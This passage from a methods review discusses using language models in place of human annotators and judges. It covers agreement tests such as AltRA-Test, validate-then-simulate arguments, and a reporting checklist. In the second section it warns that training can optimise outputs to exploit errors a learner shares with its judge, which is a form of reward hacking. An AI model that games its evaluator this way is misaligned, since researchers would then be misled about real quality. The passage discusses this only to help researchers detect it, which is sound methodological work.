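The test requires people to label many of the same items, which is uncommon in large preference datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and a few human labels for each, replaces one human label per item with the model's, and measures how much the labels agree. By default, with three labels per item, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.40 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, the mixed group's agreement may fall as low as 0.34.

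About 100 items were often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 when Omar and colleagues counted the result from each model's best prompt. The higher figure may be somewhat too high, because trying five kinds of prompt gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Either way, a researcher can't assume a new model will be an adequate replacement.

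Both tests measure accuracy on a sample of items, so a judge that shares errors with a learner can pass if the sample contains few outputs that exploit those errors. Researchers should run the tests on the final outputs of each method they compare, because a judge that passes on answers written before training may still fail on answers that training has optimised.

The tests can also reward too much consistency. Calderon and colleagues prove that when labels are categories, the ideal annotator under their test always gives the majority answer. The same consistency made the single GPT-4 rater in *AlpacaFarm* misleading. A researcher who wants to reproduce the effects of human feedback has to check the variation in the labels separately.

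Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass by agreeing with the majority of annotators while disagreeing with a minority. They suggest repeating the test within each group.

### When simulation can support a firm conclusion

Hullman and colleagues distinguish exploratory research, which looks for promising ideas, from confirmatory research, which tests a specific claim. They write about simulated participants in psychology and social science, but the distinction also applies to claims that one training method is better than another.

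They object to a common argument they call *validate-then-simulate*, in which researchers show that a model reproduces some human results, then treat its answers to new questions as if people had given them. Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, they explain that this argument holds only under two conditions. The test questions must not have appeared in the model's training data, because remembered answers make the model look better at predicting people than it is. The model's errors must also not change the quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

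The second condition is much harder to meet because errors that average zero can still be misleading. Suppose a judge overrates method A by 3 points and underrates method B by 3. Its average error is 0, but it exaggerates A's lead by 6 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

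Researchers can't verify this condition without human data on the question they are studying, and if they were already confident that it held, they would have little need for the simulation. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend statistical corrections such as prediction-powered inference for confirmatory claims. They concede that a sample large enough to estimate the simulator's bias may also be large enough to answer the question by itself. In the win-rate example, the sample needed to estimate the bias is nearly large enough to do so.

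For exploratory work, they see less risk in *simulate-then-validate*, which uses simulation to choose what to test with people. For example, a simulation could rank 20 training methods, and people could then compare the top three. But the simulation can produce false leads that waste effort. In one large replication, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from the original experiments, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. Simulation can also rule out good methods before they are tested with people. Adding one or two of the simulator's low-ranked methods to the human test would help show how often this happens.

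Hullman and colleagues expect simulated rankings to be coarser than they look, able to separate very good options from very bad ones but not to distinguish options ranked close together. They suggest that laboratories routinely publish how they used simulation to choose what to test, along with the human results, so that others can learn how coarse the rankings are in each field.

### A reporting checklist

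For any simulated result, researchers should report:

- which programs labelled the data, played the user and scored the outcome, and how each is related to the learner;
- the results with several different overseers, as *Lost in Simulation* recommends for simulated users;
- whether anyone adjusted the simulator's prompts or noise after seeing its results;
- how many people gave judgements, how the researchers chose them, and how well separate groups of people agree, as Zhou and colleagues measured with three groups.

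The other checks depend on the claim.

| Claim | Checks with simulation | Checks with people |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score ("wins 62% of comparisons") | Scores from overseers unrelated to the learner | Human judgements of a random sample of the final outputs, with a corrected score and confidence interval |
| Method ranking ("A beats B") | Full cross-testing grid, family advantages, and the ranking with placebo overseers | Human comparison of the leading methods' final outputs, plus a method that the simulator ranked low |
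| Individual prediction ("this user prefers A") | Whether predictions change with the order of the options or the simulator's prompt | Accuracy on new judgements by the same people, compared with their own consistency and with always predicting the most popular answer |
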